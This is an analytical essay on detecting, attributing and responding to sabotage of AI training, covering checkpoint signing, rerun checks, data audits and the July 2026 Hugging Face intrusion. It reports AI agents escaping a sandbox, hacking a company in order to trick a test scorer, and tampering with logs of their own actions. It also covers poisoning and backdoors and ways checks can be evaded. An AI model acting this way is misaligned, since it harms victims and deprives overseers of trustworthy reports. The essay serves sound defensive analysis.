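A customer's first claim would be for breach of contract. American law generally requires each side to perform a contract in good faith, so a seller that takes full payment while deliberately supplying poor answers may be in breach, even if the contract allowed it to refuse to answer. A customer that broke the terms itself, for instance by training a competing model, has a much weaker case. In a claim over Fable, a court would also have to decide whether a disclosure on page 13 of the system card, a technical document, was enough to inform customers.

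Consumer law concentrates on deception. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them, including by omission. Apple, for example, slowed older iPhones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down, a reasonable aim, but didn't tell owners clearly. In 2020 France's consumer authority fined Apple €25 million for the omission, and the company agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle American lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing. But many of these rules protect private consumers better than companies, so a rival AI developer may not be able to use them.

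Competition law usually lets a company choose its customers. A US monopolisation claim requires both monopoly power and conduct that unfairly excludes rivals, and European law on abuse of dominance applies only to dominant companies. By Akimitsu's measure, the market for frontier models is one of the least concentrated parts of the AI industry, so either claim would be difficult. If a company does have monopoly power, deception can count as exclusionary conduct. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit found that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly partly by misleading programmers about its Java tools, which produced software that ran properly only on Windows. Developers who agreed to give a competitor worse service or none would take a greater legal risk than one acting alone, because the law on agreements between competitors doesn't require any of them to be a monopolist.

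Computer-crime law is the least suited to this conduct. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly sends code or commands and thereby intentionally damages another's computer without authorisation, where damage includes impairing data. A company that returns weak answers from its own servers probably doesn't damage another's computer in this sense, but one that sends a customer an update that secretly slows the customer's machines might. Someone who copies a model through false accounts may also face criminal charges, though the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) whether breaking a website's terms alone makes access unauthorised.

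## Detecting sabotage from inside a programme

Unlike a customer of an online model, a developer can examine its own chips, code, data and records. It still needs a trustworthy reference to compare them with, and whoever tampered with the machines may have tampered with the reference too.

### Signatures and provenance records

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If one weight in a trillion changes, the hash changes completely. When a developer saves a checkpoint, it can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the developer signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints to detect a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Developers can sign code in the same way.

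A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a faulty chip corrupts the weights before the developer saves them, the developer signs the corrupted version. A signature also doesn't protect against a trusted insider. Jia Tan, who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, had the right to publish releases, so a valid signature would not have shown that a release was safe.

Reproducible builds would have helped more in that case. Two parties turn the same source code into a finished package on separate machines and compare the hashes. A mismatch reveals anything added to the package but not to the public source, though the comparison misses flaws in the source itself.

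Provenance records cover data and parts. A document's record shows where the developer got it and which programs changed it afterwards, and a chip's record shows who held it between the factory and the data hall. These records can expose a file or piece of hardware that someone swapped in transit. They miss tampering by the supplier that writes the record, and they can be accurate for a web page that was poisoned before the developer collected it.

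Provenance records are most useful once a developer has found a problem. If an engineer finds a poisoned source, the records show when the model first trained on it, so the developer can return to the last checkpoint before that point instead of starting again.

### Rerunning part of the computation

A developer has to repeat some of the work to find corruption that happened before signing. Repeating a whole run from new starting weights doesn't show whether the original was corrupted, because two uncorrupted runs end with different but equally valid weights. Replaying a short stretch from a checkpoint, as Google did with Gemini, avoids that problem.

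Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small models. They divided each run into segments of 50 steps, drew some at random and reran them. If a share s of the segments is bad, and rerunning a bad segment always exposes it, the chance that k draws include at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10 per cent of the segments are bad, checking 29 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. A run of a million steps has 20,000 segments, so checking 29 takes about 0.15 per cent of the run's computing. If 1 per cent are bad, the developer needs to check 299 for the same chance, which takes 1.5 per cent of the computing. If 0.1 per cent are bad, it needs to check about 3,000, which takes 15 per cent.

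With 10 draws per run, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs with a tenth of their work faked will pass. In the experiments, 31 to 49 per cent passed, depending on the type of model. Nearly all of these passed because the draws missed the faked part. The method is much weaker against a single altered segment, which the 10 draws would have included only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

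Nguyen and colleagues designed the check to catch a scientist who fakes a run, but a developer could use it on a rented data centre by rerunning segments elsewhere. It is unknown whether the check would work as well at that scale. Their largest models had about 500,000 parameters, and they didn't test the check against attackers who build records specifically to pass a rerun, although earlier researchers had shown that this was possible.

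Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give slightly different numbers if the hardware or the schedule changes, and that these differences can add up. Engineers therefore have to allow a tolerance, and the check misses any tampering that stays within it. For one image classifier, Nguyen and colleagues had to allow a tolerance of between 5 and 84 per cent of the distance the weights moved in a segment, and at 84 per cent the check detects little except work that was never done.

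A rerun also tests only the steps it repeats. In *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026), a paper on sampling algorithms, a party that hadn't produced the results recalculated them for 29 of 216 checkpoints without access to the original answers, and the numbers agreed almost perfectly. Only hashes link the other 187 checkpoints to their results, and nobody repeated the training. The recheck is therefore good evidence that the results follow from the weights, but it doesn't show that the training was sound.

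### Loss forecasts and chip tests

Comparing a run's loss with a forecast from smaller runs takes little compute but can miss narrow or subtle damage. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the loss stayed similar on faulty machines while the weights drifted away from the correct ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that an error's initial size poorly predicts its harm, since some errors fade as training continues and others bias every later update.

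Engineers can also monitor the gradient, the list of numbers that tells each training step which way to move the weights. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how consistently its entries point in one direction:

η = m² / (m² + v)

Here m is the average entry and v is the variance. Reversing the sign of a random share s of the entries multiplies η by about (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10 per cent of them cuts η to about 64 per cent of its original value, and reversing 30 per cent cuts it to about 16 per cent. When the alarm was set to trigger if η fell below 40 per cent of its value in a reference run, the check caught every run with 30 per cent of entries reversed. With 10 per cent reversed, it caught no runs on two of the three types of model. Faked records that copied the statistics of real ones were nearly indistinguishable from genuine records.

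*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step. It limited the damage from corruption in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing suits a passing hardware fault, but tampered firmware might produce the same wrong update again.

A developer can test individual chips by giving each one a calculation with a known answer. This finds chips that are slow or consistently wrong, but it misses many natural faults, which appear only under certain conditions or after long use. A saboteur can design a fault to appear under even narrower conditions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

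Checking real work avoids that problem, since the chip has no test to recognise. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and in the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap way to check the product. To test whether C = A × B, the engineer picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the full product takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes 300 million, or 0.03 per cent as many. The check almost always catches a wrong entry in C unless the entry is off by no more than ordinary rounding error. It has to run on a different chip, because a tampered chip could falsify the check's result too.

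### Data audits

A data audit looks for bad training examples, using software or by hand. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, 250 bad documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If all documents are the same length, a reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million random ones for a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Damaging a model's general performance takes far more poisoned data, which is much easier to find. If 1 per cent of the documents are bad, reading 299 random ones gives the same chance.

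The reviewer also has to recognise what is wrong. The AI reviewer in the Phantom Transfer experiment failed to do this even when given a full description of the attack. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "inductive backdoors", where neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data because the model infers both from examples that look harmless. Both attacks plant a behaviour rather than make the model worse in general, so they are better evidence of how auditors might miss subversion than sabotage.

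An auditor who can't recognise poisoned data by reading it can measure its effect by training small models with and without the suspicious source and comparing their scores.

### Access logs

Access logs record who opened a file, changed code or started a job. They are the main defence against an insider, who doesn't have to break in. But an insider's tampering may look like ordinary work, someone with enough authority can edit the logs, and often nobody reads them in time.

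Anthropic has had two recent failures of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This remained possible for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the misuse within 90 minutes.

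The other failure concerned tests that should have run without internet access. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment.

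Neither case was sabotage, and a company that discloses its failures will look worse than one that keeps quiet about them. Still, although Anthropic acted quickly once it knew where to look, it took weeks or longer to find out.

### When a check shares the fault

A rerun on identical chips with the same firmware may repeat the same wrong answer, which is the kind of agreement fast16's makers wanted. A check can fail in the same way if it shares a library, cloud provider or member of staff with the work being checked. In the LiteLLM attack, the compromised component was a security scanner.

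Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme form of hidden sabotage in 1984. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, can carry hidden instructions that add a backdoor to other programs and copy themselves into every new copy of the compiler. An engineer can read all the source code, including the compiler's, and find no sign of the backdoor.

Suppose that in 10 per cent of sabotage cases, the saboteur has tampered with a component that every check relies on, so all the checks fail. In the other 90 per cent, each check independently misses the sabotage 10 per cent of the time. One check then misses 19 per cent of all cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), two miss 10.9 per cent and three miss 10.1 per cent. More checks of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent, so a developer gains more by adding one check that doesn't rely on the shared component.

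A second clock can be enough for an independent check. *InfraRSI* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves training software. A change to the software could appear to speed up training only because it reports the wrong time, so the system compares the reported gain with the gain on its own clock and rejects the change if they differ by more than about 3 per cent. Before adopting a change, it also runs the old and new versions back to back and requires an improvement larger than the usual noise.

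A fully independent check of a training run might use another maker's chips, different software and another company's building. That costs more money. Results also differ more when the hardware is less alike, even without sabotage, so engineers have to allow a wider tolerance and will miss smaller changes. It is probably best to combine frequent exact reruns on similar machines with occasional looser ones on machines that share as little as possible.

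### How small a loss a test can find

Some sabotage leaves nothing to find except a lower score. Identical training runs already differ from one another, because of their random starting weights and the order of their data. Suppose that a benchmark score varies between honest runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of δ points at the 5 per cent significance level, an engineer needs

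n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

suspect runs, and as many trusted ones. The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the detection rate at 80. For a drop of 0.3 points, n is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 44. The table also shows the cost if each run is a thousandth the size of the main one.

| Drop in score | Runs needed in each group | Total cost, as a share of the main run |
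|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 392 | 78% |
| 0.3 points | 44 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 3.2% |
| 1 point | 4 | 0.8% |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 points | 1 | 0.2% |

A 3-point drop shows in a single comparison, since chance alone would produce so large a gap between two honest runs only about once in 45,000 comparisons. (The formula assumes that the engineer already knows σ. Estimating it takes extra runs.)

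Halving the harm that sabotage does to a model's score quadruples the number of training runs needed to detect it. A 1-point drop would go unnoticed in about seven out of ten comparisons between two runs, and a developer rarely trains its largest model even twice. A 0.3-point drop would be harder still to detect, but it would leave the model nearly as good. Sabotaging the model this way in ten places would lower its score by 3 points if the losses add up, and the developer could then detect the drop.

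Engineers can reduce the noise by giving each suspect run and its trusted partner the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, which cancels much of the random variation. If this removes 90 per cent of the variance in the difference, about five pairs are enough to find the 0.3-point drop. The benchmark also has to be large, because at a success rate of 80 per cent, sampling error alone is 0.5 points even with 6,400 questions. Some of that error cancels when both models answer the same questions.

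None of this helps if the fault appears only at full scale, as PaLM's loss spikes did.

### Why most alarms are false

A developer that runs 100 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about five false alarms even if there has been no sabotage. The probability that an alarm indicates sabotage depends on how common sabotage is among the faults a developer can't explain, and nobody knows that rate. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a test flags 90 per cent of sabotage and 5 per cent of other faults. Fewer than 2 per cent of the faults it flags would then be sabotage.

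If 100 out of 100,000 unexplained faults are sabotage, a test might flag 90 of them, along with 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, would then be correct. If each alarm takes an engineer a day to investigate, finding each real case would take about 56 days of work, so false alarms can themselves slow the programme.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

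| Independent tests that all raise an alarm | Sabotage flagged, of 100 | Innocent faults flagged, of 99,900 | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 85% |

If the second test uses the same misleading log as the first, it will repeat the false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real will stay near 1.8 per cent. Even if the second test rules out half of the false alarms, that chance will rise only to about 3 per cent.

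The three-test rule also misses 27 in 100 cases of real sabotage because it requires the tests to agree. A developer can limit these misses by requiring less evidence for some decisions than for others. One alarm could justify a rerun on other machines, while an accusation against a supplier should wait for several independent alarms or direct evidence, such as altered firmware.

### Is degraded training easy to detect?

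Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage "relatively straightforward to detect" with benchmarks and performance monitoring. They also discuss attackers who change the weights directly. Developers can detect weights that have been set to zero by counting the zeros. Adding random noise makes the loss jump, which developers would notice because they record the loss at each checkpoint. The MAIM deterrence proposal, by contrast, assumes that states can degrade one another's training covertly.

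The two views mostly concern different effects. Banerjee and Aarne are right about damage that is large, general or sudden, because the developer can compare the results with an earlier checkpoint or a forecast. They set aside attacks on training infrastructure, where the opposite view is strongest. If chips run 1 per cent slow from the first day, no benchmark score will fall and no curve will change suddenly. A loss confined to one specialised skill can also go unnoticed unless someone happens to test that skill.

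The views do conflict over a moderate loss of quality, say one point, that is present from the start. The power calculation supports Banerjee and Aarne here if the fault appears in small runs, because four trusted runs and four suspect ones would probably reveal it. But someone has to think of making the comparison and have a trusted machine to do it on.

Quiet degradation usually does little harm per run, but in research experiments one misleading failure can lead a developer to abandon a good idea. Tampering that lowers a new training method's score by half a point may cancel its whole advantage over the old one, and detecting a drop that small takes 16 runs in each group. The claim that sabotage is easy to detect is therefore least convincing for the experiments developers use to decide what to build next.

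### RAND's security levels

No widely used scale measures how well a developer could detect or resist sabotage. The nearest equivalent is a set of five security levels for protecting model weights, defined by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that its defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
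|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

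RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It called protecting a model's integrity and availability important but left both out. Many of the measures still help against saboteurs, because limits on who can reach the weights also limit who can alter them. RAND notes that theft is easier to monitor and prevent because a thief has to move terabytes out of the building. Measures that rely on this don't help against a saboteur who only needs to get a few changed lines of code in.

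On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Neither that article nor Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* says who assessed the companies or how.

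Two on-the-record statements support the report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta also writes that Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached that standard. Anthropic's admission is the better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The public evidence about OpenAI is Rosen's judgement and the two unnamed sources.

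Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. If a developer is worried about losing a few days to sabotage, these precautions could easily delay it for longer.

Outside audits could provide firmer evidence than anonymous claims. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, with more than 20 experts and leaders contributing to the rankings. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and two of them own part of it. The paper discloses this, and RAND had people without a financial interest review it. An auditor that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to be lenient, so a useful audit for sabotage would need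 independent auditors as well as independent machines.

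## Attributing sabotage and proving it to others

A developer that finds altered firmware in its accelerators knows that someone tampered with them, but not who. To attribute the tampering, it has to work out which machine the attack came from, who operated the machine, who sponsored the operator, and what they intended. It then has to convince people who haven't seen the evidence.

### Machine, operator, sponsor and intent

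| Question | Useful evidence | How an attacker can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Network addresses, server names, hosting records | Route the attack through someone else's computer |
| Which operator? | Reused code, passwords and accounts; working hours | Copy another group's code and habits |
| Which sponsor? | Payments, orders, intercepted messages | Pay through front companies, forge documents |
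| What intent? | Internal messages; what the attacker damaged and what it left alone | Stage an accident |

The machine used in an attack is usually the easiest thing to identify, but it may belong to another victim. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and used them to attack Turla's own targets. Anyone who traced those attacks only as far as the servers would have wrongly attributed them to Iran.

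Attackers can also fake the clues that investigators use to identify them. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment that matched North Korean malware. The security company Kaspersky showed that the fragment didn't fit the rest of the program, so someone had probably forged it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

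Evidence of who sponsored the sabotage is rarer, and intelligence agencies collect most of it but seldom publish it. For example, the case that the United States or an ally made fast16 still depends on a leaked file and on the skill the work required. Intent is often the hardest thing to establish.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which did not learn whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

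| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test get out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reach the internet |
| 11–13 | The agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
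| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compare evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models carried out the attack |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact a day earlier.

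Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no suspect. The company thought the agents ran on a framework built for security research, but it didn't know whether they used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. It had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier developer, according to O’Brien's *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and hacked a rival*.

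The two companies solved the case by comparing records. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and an account at a third company where the agents had stored files. OpenAI had traced the same storage account from activity inside its own systems. A forger could have planted the server name to frame OpenAI, but would have had to break into both companies to fake the evidence about the storage account.

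### Why observers judged the attack unintended

Delangue said he had worked with OpenAI for 24 hours and strongly believed there was "no malicious intent on their part". A day is a short time to judge intent, especially when the suspect holds most of the evidence. Three later findings are stronger evidence for his conclusion.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the cybersecurity tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also took credentials and private code. They left the public models alone, although a saboteur with the same access could have damaged many of them.

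The agents attacked OpenAI too. They took control of a server that supplied software packages to its research systems, and their activity made the server fail on 4 July. A company that was secretly directing an attack on Hugging Face would be unlikely to let its agents attack its own systems.

The third finding comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which analysed the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was curiosity about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

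In July both companies had said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and were mainly trying to convince the scorer that they had earned it. Neither motive is hostile to Hugging Face, but correcting the first account took six weeks and access to the agents' reasoning. The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions, so investigators couldn't rely on OpenAI's records without checking them.

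Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the company gave the agents. In an attack by AI agents, the prompt is the closest thing to an order. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to omit it, but without it outsiders can't check that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face.

An unintended attack can still be negligent. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, called switching off specific safeguards "a human decision". OpenAI's staff also missed warnings. On 27 June they linked suspicious network activity to the test that later produced the attack, but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered an unauthorised administrator account, and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

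The case also gives future saboteurs an excuse. A developer could aim its agents at a rival and then claim that the agents had escaped from a test. Investigators would need the prompts and transcripts to refute the claim, and only the developer has them.

### If OpenAI had stayed silent

For about a week OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have denied involvement in good faith.

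If OpenAI had later found out and kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, the storage account, and agent logs it had recovered from an outside machine used to launch the attack. American investigators could have demanded records from the companies that hosted the machine and the account, and then from OpenAI. They would probably still have identified the machines, but weeks or months later. Intent would have been much harder to prove, though hiding its role would have made OpenAI look guilty of more than carelessness.

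A foreign source would have been harder to identify. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. American courts can't easily obtain a Chinese developer's transcripts, so the public evidence might have consisted of a server name, which anyone can plant, and a log of an attack on an American company. If the developer had truthfully said that the attack came from an escaped test, few people in Washington would have believed it.

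### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety.

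No court has tested these allegations. According to press accounts, the suit accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public, not of intending to harm Hugging Face, so even an opponent in court isn't treating the attack as sabotage.

The suit shows how much legal powers can add to voluntary disclosure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators about more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

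### Anthropic's accusation and China's denial

The Hugging Face attribution is unusually firm because OpenAI admitted responsibility even though doing so was likely to bring lawsuits. An attribution that the accused rejects is harder to assess. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Anthropic blamed the Chinese government "with high confidence". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusation "unfounded speculation".

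Anthropic was well placed to study the operators because it had their accounts and requests from its own service. Identifying their sponsor was harder. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution at the time.

The embassy's denial is nearly worthless as evidence, because China would have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight because a false accusation could damage its credibility. But Anthropic had argued for tighter controls on China, and it could be wrong even if it was confident. Companies also have no shared definition of "high confidence". If a company had published 50 such attributions and courts or governments had later confirmed 45, readers would know roughly how far to trust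 the next one. No AI developer has a public record like that.

### Tampered parts and the Supermicro story

Sabotage through a supply chain is harder to attribute than a break-in because the tampering may have happened months earlier, at a company the victim has never heard of. A server maker may buy circuit boards from a contractor that passes part of the order to another factory. If investigators must trace a part back through four companies and have an 80 per cent chance of success at each, they will reach the source only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

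Investigators also need an untouched part for comparison, which may not exist if a saboteur changed the whole batch. The design files would help, but manufacturers often substitute components for ordinary reasons, so a difference from the design doesn't prove tampering. The factory's records and staff may be in a country whose government is the main suspect. Even friendly suppliers may refuse to share designs or customer lists because they consider them trade secrets.

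The best-known accusation of this kind is still unresolved after eight years. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Citing 17 unnamed sources, it said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021.

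The specific claim is doubtful because nobody has publicly produced an altered board. If there were physical chips on boards at dozens of companies, outsiders should by now have been able to examine at least one. The denials and tests don't settle the question, since the companies had commercial reasons to deny the story and tests on a sample can't rule out alterations to other boards. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value on the day of the report. A false accusation against a supplier can therefore do as much harm as a real attack, and a saboteur might find it easier to start a rumour than to alter a chip.

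### Retaliating against the wrong state

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model a defender that faces several possible attackers and receives a signal that may miss an attack, identify the wrong attacker or raise a false alarm. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party, so it weighs the signal against how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place.

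Suppose a state investigates 100 serious faults at its AI developers. State A caused 30, state B caused 10, and 60 were accidents. In attacks, the evidence implicates the right state 80 per cent of the time and the other state 20 per cent. Accidents produce misleading evidence against A 10 per cent of the time, and against B equally often.

| True cause | Faults | Evidence implicates A | Evidence implicates B | Evidence implicates nobody |
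|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by A | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack by B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Accident | 60 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 20 | 48 |

A is responsible in 24 of the 32 cases where the evidence points to A, or 75 per cent. B is responsible in only 8 of the 20 cases where it points to B, or 40 per cent, even though the forensic work is equally good. If the state retaliated every time, it would hit the wrong target in 20 of the 52 cases, and any of those 20 responses that were countermeasures would be unlawful.

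Retaliation makes sense if the chance p that the accused state is guilty satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

where b is the benefit of punishing the guilty state and c is the cost of punishing an innocent one. If a mistake costs twice as much as a correct response gains, p has to exceed two thirds. The defender should then retaliate when the evidence implicates A but never when it implicates B, so B escapes punishment for most of its attacks. For the other two, A gets the blame.

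The example also illustrates one of the paper's main results, that one attacker's aggression encourages the others to attack. If A doubles its attacks to 60, the evidence implicates B in 26 cases, and B is responsible for 8 of them, or 31 per cent. B is now a less likely culprit even though its behaviour hasn't changed, so it can attack more safely.

Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution always help the defender, such as reducing false alarms or leaving an attack unattributed instead of blaming the wrong state. Others can backfire. If the defender starts detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute, each suspect can hide among the others. Insisting on near-certainty can also backfire, because the defender will then rarely respond.

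*Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (Edwards and colleagues, 2017) explains why a victim that knows who attacked it may still say nothing. In the paper's model, the victim's best choice depends partly on whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame. Accusing a state that blame won't hurt may only make the victim look weak. The paper also analyses how an accident or a mischievous third party can break a peace that both sides prefer. The Hugging Face attack could have been such an accident if its source had been in a rival state.

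### Sharing the evidence

A victim can publish its forensic data so outsiders can check its reasoning. Hugging Face's reconstruction included code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text, according to Forlini. Fortune (2026) reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces with sensitive parts removed.

To prove that its training run was sabotaged, a developer would have to reveal more than Hugging Face did. The evidence might include training code, loss curves and checkpoints, which a rival would most like to see. Publishing it would also show the saboteur which check caught the tampering. The developer could first publish only hashes of its records and later show the records to chosen reviewers, though matching hashes wouldn't prove that the records were genuine when they were hashed.

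### Independent investigators

Independent investigators can examine secret evidence and publish only their conclusions. Three people from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

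That makes the finding on intent more credible, but OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

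In a sabotage case, the victim would have to give investigators similar access to its programme. It could keep its secrets from the public but not from the investigators, some of whom may also work for its competitors. If the suspect is a foreign company, investigators may be able to examine only the victim's evidence.

### Incident reporting

If developers report serious faults to a common body, investigators can find patterns that no single victim would notice. Three developers that find the same rare fault in chips from the same factory have a much stronger case than any one of them would alone. But each must reveal that something went wrong, roughly when, and which supplier was involved, which could worry customers and investors. Aviation regulators reduce that risk by keeping many reports confidential.

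Voluntary reports are probably incomplete. If California's figures are right, the difference between 27 and more than 80 incidents at OpenAI suggests as much. Mandatory reporting would add some of the missing incidents, but it can't cover sabotage that the victim mistook for an ordinary fault.

### The US-China channel

Governments could also ask each other directly. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which use nearly the same words, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that when they announced the channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency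 would use it.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Such a notice could have prevented the crisis Schneier imagines, provided it arrived before the victim's government publicly accused anyone.

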